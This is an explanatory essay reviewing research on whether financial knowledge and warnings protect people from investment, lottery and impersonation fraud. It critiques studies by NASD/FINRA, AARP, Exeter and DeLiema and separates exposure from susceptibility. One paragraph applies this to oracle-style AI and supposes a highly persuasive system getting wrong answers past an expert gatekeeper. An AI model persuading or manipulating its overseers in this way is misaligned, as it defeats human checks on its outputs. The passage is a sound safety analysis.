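# Do expertise, financial literacy and prior warnings protect people from fraud?

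## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Consumer fraud is deceiving a person into handing over money. Governments, regulators, banks and charities respond largely by running courses in personal finance and publishing descriptions of current scams, on the assumption that people who know more will lose less. Some of the evidence fits that assumption badly. The NASD Foundation's *Investor Fraud Study* (2006), by a team under the social psychologist Anthony Pratkanis, found that victims of investment fraud knew more about finance than other people. The team had expected them to know less. (The NASD was the self-regulatory body for US stockbrokers. FINRA replaced it in 2007, and the foundation took the new name.) Readers have drawn quite different lessons from that result, not all of which follow from it.

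### Three scams and what they cost

Investment fraud is the sale of a false or worthless investment with promises of profit. The 2006 team adapted an example from police recordings of real calls. In it, "Steven" says he has confidential information about a company that is about to make biodiesel from soybeans, and promises that anyone who invests now will get back 15 to 20 times their money.

A lottery scam offers a false prize that the target must pay a fee to collect. A caller might tell a widow that she has won a foreign sweepstake and will receive the money once she wires the tax on it. On the recordings, lottery callers talked about little except the prize, while investment callers called back several times and spent much of the conversation discussing the target's personal life.

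In an impersonation scam, the scammer pretends to be an official, a company or someone the target knows. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has warned of text messages that imitate a real road-toll programme and threaten late fees unless the driver pays at once. Some of the costliest cases, according to an FTC press release, start with a fake security alert, often in a bank's name, that persuades people to move their savings to "protect" the money. Knowing how bonds work might help someone with Steven's offer, but it seems unlikely to help with the toll message.

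*The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), an FTC statement to Congress, put reported fraud losses for 2025 at $15.9 billion from 3 million reports, up from $12.5 billion in 2024. Investment scams accounted for $7.9 billion, about half. Impersonation scams drew more than a million reports but only $3.5 billion in losses. Much of the rise since 2020 comes from a growing number of people who report losing $100,000 or more, so the dollar totals are a poor guide to how many people fall for scams. Allowing for unreported losses, which these totals leave out, the FTC has estimated that fraud may have cost consumers as much as $195.9 billion in 2024, the top of its range and nearly sixteen times the reported sum.

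### From target to report

A fraud has several stages, and knowledge could matter at one but not another. The fraudster picks a target, and the offer may or may not reach them. The target ignores the offer or engages with it. Someone who engages then pays or pulls out, and afterwards tells the authorities or nobody.

Fraudsters target some people more than others. In a survey of Americans aged 40 and over, college graduates had received about a third more kinds of fraudulent investment offer than non-graduates of the same age, sex and income (Christine Kieffer and Gary Mottola, in Mitchell, Hammond and Utkus, eds., *Financial Decision Making and Retirement Security in an Aging World*, 2017). Even so, more than 80% of respondents in a FINRA Foundation survey had been invited to join a potentially fraudulent scheme.

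*Exposed to Scams* (DeLiema, Fletcher and colleagues, 2019) gives the clearest picture of what happens next. It surveyed 1,408 Americans and Canadians who had reported a scam to an online tracker run by the Better Business Bureau, a consumer organization. Of these, 47% had not engaged at all, 30% had engaged but lost nothing, and 23% had lost money, so more than half of those who engaged lost nothing. One in five of the people who engaged said that a bank teller, a shop cashier or some other third party had tried to step in, and about half of that group kept their money. On a five-question finance quiz, people who had not engaged averaged 3.3 right answers, those who engaged but lost nothing 3.0, and those who lost money 2.7. That is the opposite of the 2006 pattern, but fewer than 2% of these respondents were reporting investment fraud.

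*Exposure* means being reached by a fraudulent offer, whether or not one responds. *Susceptibility* is the chance of complying once the offer has arrived. The *victimization rate* is the share of a whole group that loses money. If each person gets at most one offer, this rate equals the share exposed multiplied by susceptibility.

| Group of 100 people | Reached by an offer | Pay, of those reached | Lose money |
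|---|---|---|---|
| Know finance well | 60 | 1 in 10 | 6 |
| Know little finance | 20 | 1 in 5 | 4 |

Six of the ten victims here know finance well, and a researcher who compared the ten with the general public would find them better informed. But a knowledgeable person who got the offer was half as likely to pay as one who knew little, so knowledge does protect people in this example even though most victims have it. Repeated offers can make knowledge look even less protective, because someone with a one-in-ten chance of paying each time, who gets five offers and judges each of them afresh, has a 41% chance of paying at least once. Conversely, if fraudsters mostly rang people who knew little, victims would look ignorant even if knowledge gave no protection.

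The last stage, reporting, determines which victims researchers can study. The FINRA Foundation's *Financial Fraud and Fraud Susceptibility in the United States* found that 11% of respondents had lost money in a probable fraud, but only 4% said they had been victims when asked directly. Some victims are too embarrassed to say so, and others do not yet know they were defrauded. According to the National Law Review's *FTC and DOJ Report on Older-Adult Consumer Fraud*, the FBI contacted 10,143 people in the year to June 2026 whom it had identified as victims of bogus investments, and 77% of them had not known the investment was a scam.

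Some researchers therefore study *verified victims*, people whose losses they have confirmed from law enforcement or similar records. Everyone in the 2006 victim sample had a confirmed loss of at least $1,000, yet between 20% and 60% admitted having been defrauded, depending on how the interviewer asked. Complaints can also overcount victims, since many come from people who lost nothing. In 2024, only 38% of people who reported a fraud to the FTC said they had lost money.

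### Kinds of knowledge

Researchers usually measure *financial literacy* as the share of correct answers on a short quiz. The 2006 quiz had eight questions. One was whether mutual funds, which pool many savers' money under one manager, pay a guaranteed rate of return (they do not). Another was what happens to bond prices when interest rates rise (they fall).

Quizzes this short measure knowledge only roughly. Someone guessing has an even chance of getting any true-or-false item right, and some of the answers marked correct are debatable. The 2006 team's correct answer was that the annual percentage rate is the most important thing to compare in credit card offers, but someone who clears the balance every month might sensibly look at the fee instead. None of the eight questions covered how to check a seller or what a fraudulent offer sounds like.

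Self-rated knowledge is a different measure from tested knowledge. In the small focus groups and interviews before the 2006 survey, non-victims sounded better informed and more confident about money, and some victims called themselves "financially clueless". In the larger survey, however, investment victims scored higher on the quiz. *Overconfidence* means rating one's own knowledge, or one's own resistance to being fooled, higher than tests or events justify. The chapter in the volume by Mitchell and colleagues cites earlier work in which overconfident people were more likely to become fraud victims. It suggests that learning about finance may increase overconfidence, but notes that the earlier work did not test this possible route from knowledge to loss.

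*Persuasion knowledge* is knowledge of the tactics used to persuade people, rather than of the subject of the offer. Two of the most common tactics on the police recordings were offering the prospect of riches and making the offer seem scarce. Pratkanis's team thought that a lack of persuasion knowledge was the most plausible reason financially literate people had lost money. They compared teaching only the mechanics of investing to teaching poker players which hands win but not how to bluff. They also noticed that television shopping channels use nearly all the same tactics. A viewer who recognizes the countdown clock and the crossed-out price as sales tactics still has to find out whether the product is worth the money.

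Researchers test for this kind of knowledge by showing people lines from typical pitches, such as "There is no way to lose money on this investment", and asking how appealing they are. Over 40% of the respondents in the FINRA Foundation survey could not identify some classic warning signs. The test also measures some financial knowledge, because people need it to recognize that the returns promised in some of the lines are absurd.

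*Forewarning* means telling people, before a fraudster contacts them, that an attempt may come or how it works. Examples are a notice about fake toll messages and a lesson on false scarcity. The notice is easier to act on, but it may be of little use once fraudsters change their story. According to the chapter in the volume by Mitchell and colleagues, this is one reason some campaigns have moved from warning about particular scams to teaching people the tactics fraudsters use.

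People also pick up such knowledge from the news or from friends. Among the respondents of DeLiema and colleagues, 9% of those who had already heard of the scam lost money, against 34% of those who had not. This gap probably overstates how much the knowledge protected people, because respondents were recalling after the event what they had known before it, and because they had faced different types of scam. Only 3% of those who reported the bogus tax-collection scam had lost money. If that scam was also the best known, part of the gap is due to the type of scam rather than to knowing about it.

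### Three versions of the claim

People who cite the 2006 result tend to treat three different claims as one. The first is that knowledge gives no protection, so people who know more pay just as often as people who know less when faced with the same offer. The second is milder. It says that knowledge protects less than expected, so people who know more pay less often, but only slightly or only for a while after they have learned something. The third and strongest is that knowledge raises the risk. One plausible mechanism is that a caller praises the target's expertise, and the target then avoids asking basic questions for fear of looking ignorant.

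All three are claims about susceptibility, and comparing victims with the general public cannot show which is right unless the two groups were equally exposed to fraud. If people who know about investing move in circles where they receive more fraudulent offers, more of them will lose money even if their knowledge makes them no worse at refusing. The most direct test is to send everyone the same offer and see who complies, which researchers can do with a *simulated scam*, a harmless imitation of a fraud.

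Trade press coverage has overstated findings on financial literacy in both directions. WealthBriefing's *NASD spotlights investment scams aimed at seniors* (2006) opened with the idea that a little financial literacy can be dangerous, then said that it is "no bar" to being fooled. The NASD Foundation report was more careful, describing literacy programmes as "necessary but probably not sufficient". ThinkAdvisor's *Financial Literacy Key to Spotting Fraud* (2026) errs the other way. The finding under its headline, from the FINRA Foundation, is that people with higher financial literacy were more likely to mention nearly every type of fraud. Being able to name a fraud does not mean that a person will refuse it.

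The same distinctions matter for a proposal about artificial intelligence. An *answering system*, which writers on AI safety often call an oracle, is an AI system that can only answer questions, so it can affect the world only through people who read its answers and act on them. This restriction may make the system safer, particularly if an *expert gatekeeper*, a specialist in the subject, decides which answers anyone should believe or act on. But if the system were more persuasive than any human, that safety would depend on whether the gatekeeper could reject a wrong but very well-argued answer. The gatekeeper might know the subject thoroughly but understand little about persuasion, which is the combination that Pratkanis's team suspected in the investment fraud victims it studied.

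## Studies that compare known victims with non-victims

Most of the evidence that knowledge fails to protect people comes from studies that compare known victims with non-victims. Researchers get the names of people who have lost money to a fraud, interview them, and ask people who have not the same questions. This is easier than a random telephone survey, which would have to reach thousands of people to find as many confirmed victims of one kind of scam. But the two groups may differ in many ways besides the loss, and researchers interview the victims only after the fraud, which may have changed their answers.

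The American studies are also not fully independent of one another. *The Psychology of Consumer Fraud* (2007), Shadel and Pak's joint doctoral thesis, repeated the 2006 survey with new people. Shadel and Pak had both been on Pratkanis's team, and both worked for AARP, a US advocacy organization for older people. AARP later commissioned two larger comparisons of the same sort.

### The 2006 quiz

For the NASD Investor Education Foundation study, interviewers telephoned 165 verified victims and 150 randomly chosen adults over 45 who were not victims. They asked 79 questions, eight of which made up the finance quiz. The published percentages imply that 71 of the victims had fallen for investment fraud and 94 for lottery fraud, so the best-known finding about knowledge and fraud, which concerns investment victims, is based on 71 people.

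The 71 investment victims answered 57.75% of the quiz correctly, or about 4.6 questions out of eight, while the non-victims answered 41.00%, or about 3.3. The team thought many people in the random group might never have invested, so it picked out 73 of them as "likely active investors". These people met at least two of five conditions: they had consulted a financial planner before investing, had consulted a stockbroker, had a retirement plan beyond Social Security, had a degree, or earned more than $75,000 a year. They scored 48.29%, still below the investment victims. Lottery victims scored lowest, at 31.53%.

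| Right answers (%) | Investment victims | Likely active investors | All non-victims | Lottery victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight questions | 58 | 48 | 41 | 32 |
| Mutual funds do not pay a guaranteed return | 73 | 55 | 39 | 31 |
| "No-load" mutual funds still charge some fees | 45 | 23 | 21 | 37 |
| Bond prices fall when interest rates rise | 54 | 36 | 27 | 6 |
| Compound interest earns interest on interest | 73 | 75 | 61 | 60 |
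| Diversifying lowers the risk of losing money | 34 | 38 | 29 | 10 |

About three quarters of the investment victims' lead over the likely active investors on the quiz comes from the two questions on mutual funds and the one on bonds. People pick up facts like these by buying financial products or by listening to someone who sells them. The victims did slightly worse than the active investors on compound interest and diversification, though neither difference is large enough to mean much in groups of this size. Two thirds of the victims got the diversification question wrong. Of the topics in the quiz, diversification is the one most likely to limit a loss, because someone who puts a tenth of their savings into a bogus oil well can lose only that tenth.

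The question that contributed most to the victims' lead is also one of the oddest. It asked people to judge the statement that a no-load fund has no sales charges or other fees. The team marked "false" as the right answer, because such a fund charges no sales commission but does charge other fees. Someone who half remembers the term will probably say "true", while someone who distrusts every promise of no fees will get it right. Lottery victims did worse than the likely active investors on six of the eight questions, but better on this one and on the debatable one about credit cards.

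### Whether the groups were comparable

Among the investment victims, 68.57% had a college degree, against 37.24% of the non-victims. The victims were also more often men (65% against 46%), more often married, and less often on incomes below $30,000. The random group shows how much such differences can affect scores. If its 73 likely active investors averaged 48%, the remaining 77 non-victims must have averaged about 34%. Sorting people by education, income and financial habits thus produces a 14-point gap among non-victims alone, nearly as wide as the 17-point gap between the investment victims and the non-victims as a whole.

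The comparison with likely active investors is fairer, but that group could include a graduate with a retirement plan who had never bought a share, whereas every investment victim had put at least $1,000 into something they took for an investment. The victims' lead over this group is smaller, at 9.46 points, or three quarters of one question. The difference had a p-value of .059, meaning that if the two groups really knew the same amount, chance alone would produce a gap this large about six times in a hundred. The NASD Investor Education Foundation report described the difference as significant, although the usual cut-off is five in a hundred. A p-value of .049 would be little different in practice, and neither value is strong evidence that victims know more than comparable investors.

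The write-up also contains mistakes. The team wrote that victims had outscored non-victims by "almost 27 percentage points" and likely active investors by "almost 20", but its own table gives gaps of 16.75 and 9.46. The "almost 20" would be right as a percentage difference, since victims scored 19.6% higher than the active investors, but the "almost 27" is wrong either way. The published test statistics also imply that the analysis included about 384 people, when the team interviewed 315. Most likely it counted the active investors twice, once as their own group and once among all the non-victims. None of this changes the order of the scores, but anyone who quotes the gap should take it from the table.

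Refusals are another problem. In the random group, 78.1% of the people contacted refused to take part, compared with 50.2% of the investment victims and 58.8% of the lottery victims. The team took this as a sign that victims are more willing to listen to strangers on the telephone, and other answers are consistent with that. But it also means that the 150 non-victims came from the roughly one in five people who were willing to take part. If people who know finance well are more likely to refuse, the survey understated what non-victims know and exaggerated the gap, but if people who feel ignorant about money are more likely to refuse, it did the opposite.

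The team acknowledged that its victim lists were not random. The names came through a call centre for victims of telemarketing fraud, which had got them from its contacts in law enforcement. Victims get into such files by complaining or because investigators come across their names, so educated people with large losses may well be over-represented.

Finally, the victims took the quiz after they had lost their money, so a single interview cannot separate what they knew before the fraud from what they learned during or after it. People who have lost their savings may well read up on mutual funds, and several weeks of conversation with a bogus broker would teach them some vocabulary. The call centre's volunteers also ring victims to give them advice on prevention. On the other hand, victims who still did not believe that they had been defrauded had little reason to study.

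Shadel and Pak found the same literacy gap in their second survey, which compared 125 other investment victims with 258 non-victims. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the second survey used much the same method as the first, so education, refusals or learning after the loss could still explain the gap. There is fairly good evidence that investment victims know at least as much about finance as the general public, and much weaker evidence that they know more than other people with money to invest.

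### The opposite profile of lottery victims

The 2006 study separated two kinds of fraud victim, and the two groups fell on opposite sides of the general public on every measure below. Pooling them would have hidden this difference and suggested that knowledge had almost nothing to do with fraud, because the 165 victims together averaged about 43% on the quiz, against 41% for non-victims.

| | Investment victims | Non-victims | Lottery victims |
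|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz score | 58% | 41% | 32% |
| College degree | 69% | 37% | 24% |
| Income under $30,000 | 26% | 44% | 62% |
| Married or living as married | 69% | 45% | 31% |
| Living alone | 28% | 41% | 57% |

AARP found a similar split in 2010, when it interviewed 723 victims of various frauds and 1,509 members of the general population. Investment fraud victims were more likely than the public to be male, be married, have been to college and earn $50,000 or more. Lottery fraud victims were more likely to be single and less likely to have a college education or earn that much.

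Victims of different frauds differ partly because a bogus investment requires savings, while a bogus prize appeals most to people who badly need money. In the NASD Investor Education Foundation survey, 61% of lottery victims had worries about owing money, against 34% of non-victims, and 35% had lost a spouse or partner, against 9%. They were also more likely to feel that life had given them less than they deserved. Lottery victims' low quiz scores are therefore weak evidence that ignorance causes losses, just as investment victims' high scores are weak evidence that knowledge does. In both cases, scores are related to age, income and schooling, which may explain most of the link between scores and losses because they affect which offers reach people and which ones tempt them.

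Both investment victims and lottery victims were more likely than non-victims to read material from sales agents they did not know, though the evidence for this difference is weak (p < .10 for both groups). Both were also more likely to say that they relied on their own experience and knowledge when making an investment. The evidence for this second difference is stronger, and it appears in both the group with the highest quiz scores and the group with the lowest. Lottery victims also agreed more often than non-victims that professionals cannot be trusted, a reason for relying on themselves that investment victims may not have shared.

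### What the callers did

The 2006 team also studied how fraudsters tried to persuade victims. AARP gave it more than 600 tapes from 12 law enforcement agencies. When an agency found an older victim who was getting repeated calls from fraudsters, it forwarded that person's calls to its own office, where an investigator answered in the victim's place and recorded the conversation. The team analyzed 128 complete transcripts, covering seven kinds of scam, and noted every "influence tactic", which it defined as any method used to persuade.

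The team counted 1,103 tactics, or 8.6 per transcript. (The thesis by Shadel and Pak gives 1,112 for the same number of transcripts.) Callers used the prospect of riches, which the team called phantom fixation, 248 times, scarcity 168 times and false claims to represent a known business 121 times. They posed as an authority figure only 25 times and as a helpless young person whom the victim could rescue by buying something 15 times. Investment pitches contained the most tactics in total but the fewest different ones. They relied mainly on a reputable name, the promise of wealth and the claim that other people had already invested.

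Fraudulent call rooms gathered personal details about their targets before making the pitch. Shadel and Pak examined the "open sheets" that police had seized from these rooms. One caller, the opener, asked about the target's age, marriage, income, home and past winnings, and wrote the answers on the sheet. A second caller, the closer, used them to make the pitch. Openers also left advice in the margins, for example that a woman's husband had died of cancer and that the closer should suggest a donation to a cancer society. One con artist told the 2006 team that he spent the first 15 minutes of each call with a particular victim praying with her, because he had learned that she left all her decisions to God. Knowing how bonds work does not change the fact that, by the time of the offer, the seller knows a good deal about a buyer who knows only what the seller has chosen to tell them.

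The recordings show what callers tried on investigators who were never going to pay, so they cannot show which tactics succeed. The phone lines had also belonged to older people who had already lost money, and a caller might use a different approach with an experienced investor who had never been defrauded.

### Three explanations for the knowledgeable victim

Pratkanis's team offered three possible reasons why victims might know more than other people. The evidence for them is very uneven.

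The *knowing-doing gap*, a phrase from Jeffrey Pfeffer, a professor at Stanford's business school, means that investors may know enough to avoid trouble but fail to use that knowledge when they need it. The support in the NASD Investor Education Foundation report is mostly anecdotal. Victims often told police afterwards that they did not know what they had been thinking, and one con artist spoke of selling as much as he could before the "ether" wore off. There is some survey evidence that investment victims had more to distract them: 23% had recently lost a job, against 9% of non-victims, and 66% had developed a physically limiting condition, against 44%. But the interviewers asked about 25 kinds of trouble, so a few differences would turn up by chance, and others, such as foreclosure and a worsening financial position, could have resulted from the fraud.

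The *expert snare* is the team's name for flattery that leaves a target too proud to ask basic questions. The idea is very plausible, but it comes from an earlier book by Pratkanis and Shadel. The study doesn't measure how often callers use it, because praise for the target's expertise is not among the 13 tactics the team counted on the recordings. The nearest evidence is that investment victims relied on their own experience and knowledge more than either non-victims or likely active investors did. But self-reliant people can be defrauded without any flattery, and the lottery victims were just as self-reliant despite having little expertise to praise.

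*Low persuasion literacy*, or a lack of persuasion knowledge, was the explanation the team favoured, although it had no survey data on it in 2006. It had drafted questions about how people respond to typical pitches, including Steven's biodiesel offer, but cut them because the questionnaire was too long. Shadel and Pak measured persuasion literacy in their second survey, where investment victims did better than non-victims on financial literacy but were less able to identify the lines that con artists use. This result is more persuasive than it may look, because hindsight should have helped the victims, who had heard such lines from someone who then took their money. It also counts somewhat against the idea that they learned about finance after the loss, because people who study after a fraud would presumably read about fraud too.

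Other surveys give this explanation mixed support. For the FINRA Foundation's *Senior Fraud Risk Survey* (2007), interviewers asked 101 known investment fraud victims and 464 investors aged 55 to 64 to rate sales lines from 1 (not at all interested) to 7 (extremely interested). Victims averaged 2.56 and the others 2.53 for a fully guaranteed investment with "no way to lose", and 3.00 and 2.89 for one that would return at least 50% a year. The widest gap was over a chance to get in early on a revolutionary technology (2.99 against 2.60), and none of the differences was marked as significant. In AARP's 2010 interviews, by contrast, victims aged 50 and over were more interested than the public in six of ten offers built on persuasion tactics, including an investment with a guaranteed return. Both surveys measured interest, which is different from persuasion literacy, since a person can find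 a line attractive and still recognize it as a trick. Low persuasion literacy remains the best supported of the three explanations, but most of that support comes from one survey by two of the people who proposed it.

### The Exeter study

In Britain, the usual source for the claim that knowledge can make people more vulnerable to fraud is *The psychology of scams* (2009), a report from the Office of Fair Trading, a former government consumer protection body. Psychologists at the University of Exeter did the research and concluded that victims often have better than average background knowledge of the scam's subject, and that such knowledge can increase the risk of falling for it.

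That conclusion comes from interviews. The researchers spoke to 30 self-described scam victims, recruited through advertisements, complaints to consumer bodies or an earlier questionnaire and paid £50 each. They analysed the 25 who had actually lost money. Several of these had known something about the business in question. One was used to dealing with brokers on the London Stock Exchange and did not think the fraudster would be any different. Another had worked in the fuel industry for years and bought into a story about alternative fuel. The Exeter team interpreted such cases as overconfidence, but the victims' accounts sound more like familiarity. They knew that real businesses of this kind existed, so the false one seemed possible.

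The interviews help show how this might happen. They cannot show that it happens more often to people who know the subject, because the researchers did not test anyone's knowledge or interview people who had received the same offers and thrown them away. They therefore had no average to support the phrase "better than average". In their conclusions they wrote that, judging from the interviews, people with experience of legitimate lotteries "may be" more likely to fall for a bogus one, but in the summary at the front of the report they wrote "are". The finding was also not quite independent of the American work. The Exeter team had expected it, and cited the thesis by Shadel and Pak as confirmation before presenting any interviews.

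The interviews are better evidence that people can know an offer is probably false and still pay. One man sent £12 to claim a prize of more than £5,000 although he believed he would never get it, because the stake was so small beside the reward. Others avoided being reminded of their doubts by hiding their decision from a husband or wife who would have told them not to be so foolish. These people already knew the offer was probably false, so a warning that scams exist would have told them nothing new.

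The Exeter team also ran a questionnaire in two waves. It mailed the first to 300 volunteers on the university's research panel and got 103 usable replies. It delivered the second by hand to 1,000 households in two Somerset towns and got 116 usable replies. About one in ten respondents in each wave had fallen for a scam, so each comparison rests on roughly a dozen victims. The second version asked people to rate their background knowledge of the scam's topic, but the published analysis doesn't compare victims' ratings with non-victims', so the questionnaire adds no evidence on the claim about knowledge.

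The same study makes another surprising claim, that victims put more effort into analysing scams than non-victims do, but the data for this are also thin. In the first wave, the difference between victims and non-victims fell just short of significance (p = .06), though people who had nearly fallen for a scam scored clearly higher than non-victims. In the second wave the difference was significant, but answers to the four questions meant to measure effort were only weakly related. The scale's reliability was .37, where 1 is perfect, and the researchers' own minimum was .65. They used it anyway because it had worked in the first wave.

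A more basic problem with the comparison is that victims described how they felt about an offer they had responded to, while non-victims described how they felt about one they remembered receiving. People spend longer on a letter they answer than on one they throw away, as the Office of Fair Trading report itself pointed out, so the result does not show that careful analysis fails to protect people. The groups also differed far more in trust than in effort. In the first wave, whether someone was a victim, a near-victim or neither accounted for 46% of the variation in trust in the sender and 12% of the variation in effort.

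The best-supported Exeter finding is that some people respond to scams repeatedly. In a mailing experiment at the end of the project, about 15% of those who replied said they had responded to a scam before, and these people were consistently more inclined to respond again. The researchers estimated that between 10% and 20% of the population is especially vulnerable. They also cited earlier research for the Office that estimated a victim's chance of falling for another scam within a year at 30%, compared with about one in fifteen for adults in general.

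Past victims' higher risk does not mean that they learned nothing from being defrauded, which is arguably the most vivid way to learn about fraud. People who respond once were probably much easier to persuade than average to begin with, so they could become more careful and still be four times as likely as others to be caught. The questionnaire gave a small hint of this, as actual victims agreed slightly less than near-victims with statements such as that they had believed whatever the sender told them. The Exeter team suspected that a real loss had made the victims warier.

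### Attitudes, trading and trusted friends

Later American surveys focused less on what victims know and more on how they think and behave. In 2016 interviewers for AARP spoke to 214 known investment fraud victims and 814 people from the general investing public. Comparing victims with other investors avoids one of the main problems of the 2006 survey, in which many people in the comparison group may have had no investments.

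Of the victims, 60% agreed that acquiring money is among the most important achievements in life, compared with 41% of the other investors. Also, 48% of the victims agreed that the most profitable returns are often in investments that the government does not regulate, compared with 30% of the other investors. This second belief would be particularly harmful to a knowledgeable investor, who would see a lack of registration as an attraction rather than a warning. The victims could also have learned it from the person who defrauded them, since fraudsters have an incentive to explain why their product is not registered. Interviews held after the fraud cannot show whether the belief came before it.

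The FINRA Foundation's 2007 survey points to another route into fraud, through people the victim knows. Of its known victims, 70% had bought an investment on the recommendation of a friend, relative, neighbour or colleague, against 36% of the other investors. Among the victims who accepted that they had been misled, 82% had met the broker or company through a mutual friend or a family member. These buyers may never have used their knowledge of finance, because a friend had apparently done the checking. Checking was uncommon in the national sample, where 65% had never looked up whether a broker was registered and 79% had never looked for past violations of the law. The victims were aged 25 to 85 and the other investors 55 to 64, so the groups were not well matched, but age seems unlikely to explain the gap between 70% and 36%.

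The largest relative difference in AARP's 2016 survey was in how often people invest. Among the victims, 42% made five or more investment decisions a year, against 11% of the other investors. Frequent investors are likely to know more about bonds and mutual funds than someone who bought an index fund years ago and left it alone, but they will also have considered more offers, some of them false. The victims also got more calls from people selling investments, with 58% getting at least one a month, against 32% of the other investors. Some of those calls will be a result of the fraud, because fraudsters put people who have paid once on a "suckers list" and approach them again.

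## Population surveys of who is targeted and who loses money

A list of known victims leaves out everyone who received the same offer and turned it down, as well as victims who never complained to anyone. Researchers can reach both groups by surveying the general population and asking people whether a fraudster has ever approached them and what happened next. In a *random-sample survey*, researchers choose whom to contact at random, so the answers should resemble the whole population's to within a calculable margin of error.

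Population surveys need many interviews to find enough victims. If 1% of people have bought a bogus investment in the past five years, a survey would need about 7,100 interviews to find as many investment victims as the 2006 NASD study had. Surveys also miss people who refuse to take part, and they can count only those victims who know about the fraud and will admit it to a stranger.

### Losses that people do not call fraud

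For its 2013 report, the FINRA Foundation tried to count fraud victims who will not admit they were defrauded. In the autumn of 2012, a research firm surveyed 2,364 Americans aged 40 and over online. It described 11 kinds of offer that are often fraudulent, such as a foreign lottery win or a stake in an oil or gas venture, without telling respondents that they often are. For each kind, it asked whether they had received such an offer, whether they had accepted it and whether they had lost a substantial sum. It also asked directly whether they had ever put money into a fraudulent investment. In answer to the indirect questions, 11% reported losing money, while 4% said yes to the direct one.

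Part of this gap may come from investments that failed without fraud. The most common losses followed free-lunch investment seminars (4% of respondents), penny stocks (3%) and oil and gas ventures (2%). Someone who bought a cheap share on a tip and lost money when its price collapsed could count towards the 11% even if nobody had lied. But the survey covered only 11 kinds of offer and relied on people's memories, so it must also have missed some real frauds. The 11% is therefore a rough figure, though honest failures are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

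Few of these losses are reported to the authorities. The 11% amounts to about 260 people, but only 86 respondents said they had invested in a fraud, and 39 of those had reported it to anyone. A quarter of the 39, or about ten people, had gone to law enforcement. Researchers who get victims' names from police files may therefore be studying something like one probable victim in 25. Among those who had not reported the fraud, 53% thought that doing so would have made no difference, 40% did not know where to turn and 27% cited embarrassment.

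The firm recruited respondents from two online panels, whose members get rewards for answering surveys, and filled quotas to match the census on region, age and ethnicity. The sample was therefore not random, although people often cite it as if it were. Quotas cannot correct for other differences between people who join such panels and people who don't, such as how much time they spend online.

The Health and Retirement Study, which follows a nationally representative sample of Americans over 50, comes closer to the ideal. Its earlier rounds asked a single question, whether the respondent had been the victim of financial fraud in the past five years, and about 5% said yes. DeLiema, Deevy and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring the Prevalence, Risk Factors, and Financial Consequences of Fraud*, describe a set of more specific questions that they put to about 1,260 randomly chosen members of the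 2016 sample. One asked about investing after a meeting with a free meal, and another about investing with an unknown caller. The team tried to avoid words such as "fraud" and "victim", because earlier research had found that they make women and older people less willing to disclose a loss. (Two of the five investment questions mention fraud all the same.)

The team reported that 8% had experienced at least one form of investment fraud in five years. The rates for the five questions add up to only 6%, so 8% looks too high. The new wording may therefore have uncovered fewer hidden victims than it seems. The most commonly reported item was investing after a free meal, which could include buying a genuine annuity.

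Different surveys can give very different totals. An online survey of 3,087 adults by DeLiema and colleagues in October 2023 found that 19% had lost money to a scam in the previous 12 months. It used quotas rather than random selection, and it covered scams involving fake debts, fake jobs and government impostors as well as investments. A single overall rate is therefore of little use for judging whether knowledge protects people. Comparisons between groups within one survey are more useful, provided that the survey distinguishes people who received an offer from those who lost money to it.

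### What different surveys would find in one town

In the small example in the first section, financially literate people made up most of the victims although they were harder to fool. A larger example shows what results different surveys would give in such a case. Suppose a town has 1,000 people who know finance well and 1,000 who know little about it. Fraudsters work from lists of shareholders, so they pitch a bogus investment to 60% of the literate group and only 10% of the others. Among those who hear the pitch, 5% of the literate people and 15% of the others pay.

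| | Literate | Less literate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Hear the pitch | 600 | 100 |
| Pay, of those who hear it | 5% | 15% |
| Victims | 30 | 15 |

Suppose half the residents of a town know finance well, and 45 residents lose money to a fraud. A researcher who traced all the victims would find that two thirds of them know finance well. A survey that asked every resident only about losses would show that financially literate people were twice as likely to be victims (3% against 1.5%). If the survey also asked who had heard the pitch, it would show that, among those who had, literate people were a third as likely to fall for it. All three results would be correct, but only the last measures susceptibility.

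In the same example, a finance course could increase the number of victims. If it made the less literate group as resistant as the others and changed nothing else, the group's victims would fall from 15 to 5. But some students might open brokerage accounts and end up on fraudsters' lists. If fraudsters then pitched to 60% of this group too, it would have 30 victims, even though each member would be a third as likely to fall for a pitch as before the course.

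Surveys often don't clearly separate people who are targeted by fraud from people who lose money to it. The FINRA Foundation's report used "fraud susceptibility" for any involvement with fraud, including just being contacted, so some of its statements about who is susceptible are about who receives fraudulent offers.

### Literacy and loss

Using answers to questions in the 2016 Health and Retirement Study, DeLiema and colleagues found no consistent link between fraud and scores on a short quiz about interest, inflation and diversification. Each additional correct answer was associated with a lower chance of having invested with an unknown caller, by about 0.12 percentage points on a base of 1%. It was also associated with a higher chance of having invested after a free meal, though the evidence for this was weak (p < .10). People with savings getting more seminar invitations could explain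 both results, but the questions did not cover who had received offers.

The estimated effect of financial literacy on the risk of any investment fraud was almost exactly zero, but the estimate was imprecise. The margin of error for each right answer was about two percentage points either way, on a base of 8%, so each right answer could have cut or raised the risk by a quarter. With only around 13 people reporting each of the rarer kinds of fraud, the survey could have missed a useful degree of protection.

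The Better Business Bureau's 2018 survey handles exposure better, because everyone in it had encountered a scam and reported it. As the first section described, respondents who lost money scored lower on the finance quiz than those who ignored the scammer. However, DeLiema and colleagues emailed more than 90,000 people and received only 1,408 usable replies, a response rate under 2%. The median loss among their respondents was $600, against $152 among all people who reported to the Bureau's tracker that year, so people with larger losses were probably more likely to respond. The people who report scams are also a selected group, since most people simply delete a fake email. If financially literate people are more likely than others to report a scam that they saw through, the survey overstates their resistance.

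The FINRA Foundation's *New Fraud Research*, the press release for the survey, says in its headline that low literacy and isolation "increase" the likelihood of being scammed, but the survey found only a correlation. Victims were also poorer and lonelier than non-victims, and 38% of them could not have raised $2,000 within a month, compared with 20% of non-victims. Some of them may have been unable to raise it because of the scam itself.

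DeLiema, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Does One Size Fit All?*, analysed 1,375 people who had reported scams to the Bureau. This is almost certainly the same survey, since the 2019 team could not classify 33 of its 1,408 respondents, which leaves 1,375, so it is not independent confirmation. It adds a breakdown by type of scam. About 40% of the reports concerned *threat-based scams*, in which the scammer claims that something bad has happened and demands money to put it right, and 28% concerned *opportunity-based scams*, which promise a reward. The rest were mostly fake purchases and phishing (messages that imitate a trusted organization to get personal information).

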